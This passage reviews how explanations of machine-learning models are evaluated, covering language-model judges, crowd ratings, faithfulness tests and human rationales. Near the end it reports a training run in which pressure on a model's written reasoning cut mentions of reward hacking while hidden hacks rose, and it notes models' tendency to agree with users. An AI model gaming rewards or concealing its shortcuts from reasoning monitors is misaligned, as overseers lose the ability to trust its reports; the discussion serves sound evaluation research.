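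In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people on Prolific rated explanations of film recommendations on six statements, such as whether the explanation helped them understand the recommendation, and 14 language models rated the same explanations. The model closest to people, a version of Grok, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.446 with them and a Kendall's tau of 0.409. Tau is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.409 means agreement on about 70% of pairs, ignoring ties. That level of agreement is useful for spotting a bad type of explanation but not for replacing people's scores.

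Even a high agreement figure can be uninformative. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked 12 people and three language models to pass or fail 24 explanations of software failures on four criteria.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by models | Model agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
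| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

On all four criteria, the models agree with people less often, on average, than a judge that passed every explanation without reading it. Such a judge's agreement rate would equal the share of explanations that people pass, shown in the first column of figures. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published shares, is at most about 0.16 for any model on any criterion. Porbeck and colleagues nevertheless call the models a reliable proxy on the first three criteria.

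The poor result may be due to the choice of explanations rather than the models. All 24 explanations came from one model that had received all the available information, and people passed most of them, so there were few bad explanations for a judge to catch. In a separate test with more varied explanations, the scores were more informative. With one model, repairs worked 89% of the time after explanations scored in the top quarter and 34% after those in the bottom quarter, though the information that improved the explanations was also available for the repairs. A set of explanations for validating a judge should include many bad ones.

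### Predicting an average and reproducing a panel

In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, people hardly agreed with each other, with alphas between 0.04 and 0.11. The best model still scored 0.446, presumably because the researchers compared it with people's average ratings, which are much less noisy than one person's.

Suppose that people's ratings of an explanation have a mean of m and a variance of v, and that a judge predicts j. The judge's expected squared error for one randomly chosen person is

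(j − m)² + v.

A judge that predicts the average rating perfectly makes the first term zero and leaves the second unchanged. It gives a 3 both to an explanation that everyone rates 3 and to one that half the people rate 1 and half rate 5.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the variation among people's answers. Porbeck and colleagues asked each model about each explanation 12 times, to match the 12 people. On whether the explanation identified the problem, DeepSeek's 12 answers were unanimous for 92% of the explanations, compared with 42% for the 12 people. Using many different models helps only a little. For the simplest type of film explanation, the standard deviation of people's ratings was about 1.3 points on a five-point scale, while for the 14 models it was between 0.55 and 0.8.

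Giving the models personas is not a proven solution. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, finds that simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers nearly universal. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that models imitating particular individuals don't yet reproduce those people's views. Domnich and colleagues had more success training a separate model on each of four people's ratings. Three of the models predicted their person's class 87% to 90% of the time and the fourth did so 66% of the time, but this approach requires collecting each person's ratings first.

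### The case for and against a judge

Language models cost less than human judges, which allows comparisons that would be too expensive with people. Wardatzky and colleagues obtained 8.9 million ratings from models and about 10,000 from people, and could test only five of their 18 ways of writing an explanation on people. Models seem good enough for early screening, since they and the people ranked the same type last. Fatigue and shifting standards don't affect the models' ratings, but with a little randomness in the settings, eight of the 14 models gave identical output in fewer than half of repeated runs.

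One objection to using language models as judges is that they may favor text like their own. Wardatzky and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges preferred answers from their own model family. This is a serious problem when a model from the same company writes some of the explanations, because the bias then distorts the comparison between explanations rather than shifting all scores equally. Domnich and colleagues also warn that developers who optimize for a judge's score may end up with explanations that suit the judge but not the reader.

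A judge also inherits the biases of the ratings used to train or check it. People in the film study liked one type of explanation best even though the model that wrote it had no information about the viewer's taste or how the recommendation was made, so anything it wrote about them was invented. Both people and models gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer or harder to read. A judge that agreed perfectly with these people would also reward length and invention. The judge's instructions can add bias too. Wang and colleagues gave their judge three CounterEval criteria for scoring edited texts, but the instructions also stated whether each edit had changed the classifier's answer, so the scores may partly repeat that automatic measure.

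### Letting people check the judge

Hong and Roth had people and a language model make predictions on an overlapping set of items and reported how often the two agreed. This check was sensible because explanations had improved the models' predictions far more than people's. Researchers can also use a similar overlap to correct a model judge's score.

Suppose a judge rates 10,000 explanations and passes 90% of them. People rate a random sample of 200 and pass 79%, while the judge passes 92% of the same 200. By the judge's standards, the sample is two points better than the full set, so the people's score is probably a little too high as well. The corrected score is

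h − λ(jₛ − j),

where h is the people's score on the sample, jₛ is the judge's score on the sample, j is the judge's score on the full set, and λ says how far to trust the judge. With λ = 1 the result is 79 − (92 − 90) = 77%. With λ = 0 it is just the people's 79%. The judge's leniency cancels out, because only the difference between its two scores matters. Unlike the machine prior in neuron evaluation, the correction doesn't alter anyone's ratings.

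The best λ is the slope of the line that predicts people's ratings from the judge's in the sample. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the correction reduces the sampling variance to roughly 1 − ρ² of its value with human ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.8, the 200 human ratings with the correction are about as precise as 540 without it. At 0.4 they are only as precise as about 240, so a mediocre judge saves very little money if the researcher wants an accurate score.

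The sample of explanations used to check a model judge against human ratings has to be random, and each system under comparison needs its own sample, in case the judge scores one of them more leniently. Raters shouldn't see the judge's scores. A new version of the judge needs a new check, but the old human ratings can be reused if the explanations haven't changed.

The ratings used to check a model judge also have to come from people. If the raters consult a chatbot, the check compares one model with another, and the judge will look very accurate. Because the check needs only a few hundred ratings, a researcher can use a better platform, ask raters for written reasons and closely examine the records of what they pasted.

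## What crowd scores can and cannot show

Even if the workers are people and not chatbots, read carefully, and nearly all approve of the explanations, researchers learn only that the explanations are plausible to people like these workers, not whether the explanations are faithful.

### Why approval does not establish faithfulness

1. A worker sees an input, the model's answer and an explanation, but not the computation that produced the answer.
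2. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. One might call the film review from the first section negative because "the acting was terrible", and the other because it contains "husband".
3. If both models come with the rationale "the acting was terrible", workers see exactly the same screen, so they will approve equally often.
4. The rationale is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.
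5. The approval rate therefore can't show whether the rationale is faithful.

Recruiting more workers wouldn't show whether an explanation describes the model accurately, because they would all see the same screen. Film critics couldn't tell either, because they know about acting but not about the model. Schuff and colleagues make the same point by imagining that someone keeps an explanation but replaces the system behind it with one that decides differently. Readers would find the explanation as convincing as before, though it would no longer describe the system.

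Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human labels. Human labels favor explanations of what the model should have done, but a method should explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a prediction whose real basis they would have rejected.

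The argument shows that approval can't settle the question, but approval may still be some evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds of faithfulness after approval = odds before × (share of faithful explanations approved) / (share of unfaithful explanations approved).

Suppose half of a set of explanations are faithful. If workers approve 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones, then 60% of the approved explanations are faithful. But researchers can only estimate those approval rates from explanations whose faithfulness they have already tested in some other way. The rates also depend on the model. If a model relies on words like "husband", its faithful explanations look silly, so an approved explanation is less likely to be faithful than a rejected one.

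Researchers can also test faithfulness by planting a cue in the training data, like the commas and full stops in the beer reviews, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether the explanations mention it. Or they can delete the words that an explanation names and see whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that deletion is unreliable for large language models, which may predict the same sentiment even after every sentiment word is gone. They accept that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against an explanation that cited those words as the reason. The models' answers can also vary between identical runs or change when a comma is removed, so researchers should repeat each run and compare the result with the effect of deleting other words.

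No test is likely to show that a method is always faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect critics to keep finding inputs where the two diverge. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks and kinds of input.

### When plausibility matters in its own right

Explanations are for users, so users' opinions are part of what an evaluation should collect. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation may be too technical for anybody to act on. Schuff and colleagues add that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Plausibility is therefore worth measuring, as long as nobody presents it as faithfulness.

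In some uses, faithfulness hardly matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a language model's explanation as an argument for people to assess. A medical system could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. If the doctor can check that evidence in the patient's records, it makes little difference whether the evidence caused the model's output.

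The judge's case is different because a defendant is entitled to object to whatever the prediction was actually based on. Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is true in court but seems too strong for their own medical example. If readers would decide differently after learning that the explanation had nothing to do with the model's computation, the evaluation has to test faithfulness. Otherwise, it still has to test whether the explanation is true, since workers can approve of a false explanation that sounds convincing.

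### Preference and performance

Users' opinions are also a poor guide to how well an explanation helps them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed Mechanical Turk workers 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgment with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. The list could be wrong, and for one plate of apples and beets it included avocados and bacon.

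In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision from the explanation. This is a proxy task, as in the title, because it substitutes for the task people would use the system for. In the second experiment, 65 people made the decision themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation, for 12 meals each.

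| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

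People preferred the similar meals in the first experiment and the ingredients in the second, so a developer who went by preference would have chosen differently depending on which experiment they ran. The accuracy scores in the first experiment gave no sign that the similar meals would help people catch mistakes. In the second, people caught significantly fewer mistakes with the ingredients than with the similar meals (p = 0.01).

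Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People who predict the AI's decision have to study the explanation, and they found the ingredients more demanding. When people make their own decision, they can skip the explanation and follow the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people made decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay attention. This account is plausible but unproven, because the two tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether participants knew the right answer. The reversal is fairly secure, since the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

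Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% with no AI. But the AI's recommendations were right for 75% of the meals, so people with explanations did no better than the AI alone.

Palod and colleagues cite a related finding by Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), that people trust responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones when they see each response alone. For *Why Would You Suggest That?*, the researchers asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI's help. The AI's responses came in 11 styles. Some gave no explanation, others gave one before or after the headline, and for two styles the researchers had told the model to give a false reason. People rated each response on statements such as "I trust this assistant", then ranked groups of responses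 by trustworthiness.

The ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5, and trust did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60). Most differences in the rankings were significant, and false reasons ranked below ordinary ones.

The citation somewhat overstates the result. A non-significant difference doesn't show that trust was equal, and the statement was about the assistant, not the explanation. The rankings don't show that people can detect unfaithfulness either. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary explanations were faithful, and participants had no access to the model. Participants probably ranked the false reasons lower because those seemed less plausible. The ratings are more relevant than the rankings to ordinary use, because people usually see one response at a time.

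*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) compared trust with quality more directly by showing participants two responses to a query, one objectively better, and asking which they trusted more. Participants then chose again with explanations added. Their choices did not always favor the better response. Opinions also did not match performance in the study by Palod and colleagues. Participants found reasoning traces and their summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, but those who saw traces judged answers as accurately as any other group.

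### Human rationales as a yardstick

Researchers can avoid asking for opinions by comparing a model's rationale with one that people marked in advance. This assumes the human rationale is good. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this by running automatic tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness on human rationales from six datasets. Their sufficiency score is 1 minus the drop in the model's confidence when it sees only the rationale, so the best possible score is 1.

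The most accurate model tested was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. On five of the six datasets, human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for two much simpler models. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only 0.3 to 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. A rationale that matches the human one perfectly can therefore score poorly on both measures.

Some low scores were the annotator's fault. One annotator, marking evidence for the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. Another marked only one of two insults in a comment. The comment was just as clearly an attack without the marked insult, so comprehensiveness was 0.001.

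In other cases the rationale was fine but the score was misleading. One pair of sentences says that a man "sits" on a couch and that he is "laying" down on it. A person can see the contradiction from those two words alone, but their sufficiency score was 0.002 because the model had not learned that they conflict. In the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the annotators marked nothing, and this empty rationale scored 0.971 because the model classifies comments as harmless by default.

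Carton and colleagues correct for such assumptions by comparing each rationale with an empty one. If S is the rationale's sufficiency and S₀ is that of an empty rationale, the corrected score is (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀), which gives the empty rationale a score of 0.

Overlap with human rationales is also a more useful measure for some purposes than others. Sen, Samory and colleagues, in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, think that it can help people decide whether to accept a spellchecker's suggestion, but reveals little about a contested concept such as sexism. They add that a content moderator may want a model that relies on the same evidence as a person would, while a social scientist looking for new patterns may want evidence that people have overlooked, in which case low overlap could be a good sign.

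Even where comparison with human annotations is appropriate, counting shared words can hide important differences. Sen and colleagues give the example "He's not too bad", in which a person marks "not", "too" and "bad". A model that selects "not" and "bad" and a model that selects "too" and "bad" both get a word-level F1 of 0.8, but the second omits the negation. Annotators are also told to mark all the evidence in some datasets and just enough of it in others, so a model that seems thorough on one dataset can seem to select too many words on another.

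Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous or subjective. One simple way is to collect rationales from several people and score the model against the closest match. In the example from the first section, the model's highlight "terrible" has an F1 of 0.4 against "the acting was terrible", but would score 1 if another annotator had marked only "terrible". Adding references can raise this score but never lower it, so it needs a human baseline. Researchers can compute one by scoring each annotator's rationale against those of the others, using the same number of references as for the model.

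A rationale that resembles human ones may still not help people. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, used a model whose highlights had matched human annotations well in earlier work. They asked 480 Mechanical Turk workers to predict what share of other people would call a comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. Workers who saw only the model's prediction were right 52.5% of the time, and those who also saw its highlights 52.4%. The highlights reduced the average time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds.

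This study's design is worth copying. When a model is accurate, an explanation can improve people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the model. The researchers therefore chose many comments that the model got wrong, so its accuracy was only 37.5%. They also recruited enough workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement, which makes the lack of one more informative than in most studies.

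Highlights without a prediction changed the kind of mistake workers made. They placed 35% of comments in too low a range, up from 28% with no help, and 13% in too high a range, down from 18%. The model tends to highlight nothing when it rates a comment as harmless, so workers may have taken a lack of highlights to mean that a comment was harmless.

### When a score becomes a target

A score that works when researchers first adopt it can stop working once developers compete on it. Schuff and colleagues looked for this on the public leaderboard for HotpotQA, which ranks systems by how closely their answers and supporting sentences match the references. They correlated this score with crowd ratings in successive 12-month windows of submissions. The correlations were moderately positive in the early windows and fell over time, some below zero. Schuff and colleagues see the decline as a case of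 Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Workers rated only ten real systems, so each window contains very few. Later systems may also have had scores close to each other, which would lower the correlation even if the score was still as valid.

Developers can also optimize models for crowd ratings. In the film recommendation study in the previous section, people gave higher ratings to longer explanations, so optimizing for those ratings would probably produce longer explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models already tend to agree with their users, and that developers train them to sound coherent and helpful. These models are therefore likely to get high ratings whether or not their explanations are faithful. In the formula above, such training raises the share of unfaithful explanations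 that people approve, until approval is almost no evidence of faithfulness.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives a clearer example, although it doesn't involve a crowd. Google analyzed a small, non-production training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking (getting a good grade through a shortcut) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the drop.

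Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was hacking far less. If the signs of hacking in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, the number of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

Training on crowd ratings could have a similar effect. If workers reject explanations that mention "husband", a system can get better ratings by leaving the word out, even though the classifier still uses it. Schuff and colleagues suggest that using several scores would have slowed the decline on the leaderboard. Several scores offer little protection if they are strongly correlated, as most of the CounterEval criteria are. It is safer to keep at least one test of the model's behavior, such as the planted cue, out of training.

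### From reviews and paid strangers to experts

Many of the studies in the earlier sections use reviews of films, beers or products, where a few words often reveal the label. Carton, Rathore and Tan measured how much this matters by removing random words from human rationales and repeating the automatic tests. For film reviews, short film comments and personal attacks, sufficiency fell slowly and the removed words were still informative on their own, because the rationales were redundant. For fact-checking, pairs of sentences and questions about passages, sufficiency fell quickly because more of the words were necessary.

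A method that picks out a few strong words may do well on film reviews but fail on a contract or a medical article, where the evidence depends on several passages together. The legal study described earlier, in which a lawyer rejected most of the rationales from two methods, fits this pattern. A good result on film reviews is a reason to test a method on harder texts, but it is weak evidence that the method will work on them.

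It is hard to predict how experts will differ from crowd workers. Experts can spot flawed reasoning that a lay reader would accept, so explanations should be more useful to them. But some of Łajewska and Balog's participants dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt confident about the topic, and experts may often feel confident.

Higher stakes don't guarantee that people will read more carefully. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer mental shortcuts to analysis even in medical diagnosis. A professional who uses a system for months may learn when it fails, or may stop checking because it rarely fails. A ten-minute experiment with errors on a quarter of the items can't show which will happen.

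For a high-stakes system, a crowd study is most useful as a first stage, to remove explanations that are incoherent or hard to follow. The next stage should test the intended users on realistic cases and compare their decisions with and without explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest recording accuracy, time, workload and how often people harmfully override the system. If users or the people affected by a decision will treat the explanation as the real reason for it, the system also needs a test of faithfulness, which user satisfaction cannot replace.

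### Claims and tests

The table lists the main tasks from this and earlier sections.

| Task | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support | Extra test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or rate an explanation | People like these raters find it convincing | It is faithful, or it helps people decide | Planted cues for faithfulness; a decision task for usefulness |
| Choose between explanations or rank them | One is more convincing than another | Any of them is good enough to use | A yes-or-no question about the winner |
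| Compare a rationale with human highlights | The system selects the words that annotators selected | The model relied on those words, or other selections are wrong | Deletion tests on the model; several human references |
| Guess the label from the rationale alone | The selected words are enough for a reader | The rationale includes all the important evidence | The same task with the complement, and with random words |
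| Guess the label from the complement alone | Little evidence remains outside the rationale | The rationale makes sense to a reader | The same task with the rationale |
| Guess the label from a counterfactual rationale | The system found words that suggest the other label | The words mean the same in the full text | Show the full text afterwards and ask |
| Rate a counterfactual explanation | People believe they could follow the advice | The advice would change the model's answer | Run the model on the changed input |
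| Predict the model's answers | The explanation conveys how the model behaves on similar inputs | The model reasons as described, or people will decide better | Planted cues; a decision task |
| Judge answers or make decisions with the model's help | People do better with this mix of right and wrong answers | The explanation is faithful, or experts would benefit equally | Planted cues; a repeat with the intended users |
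| Label inputs for a neuron description | The description matches the inputs that activate the neuron | The neuron affects the model's answer | Change the activation and observe the answer |
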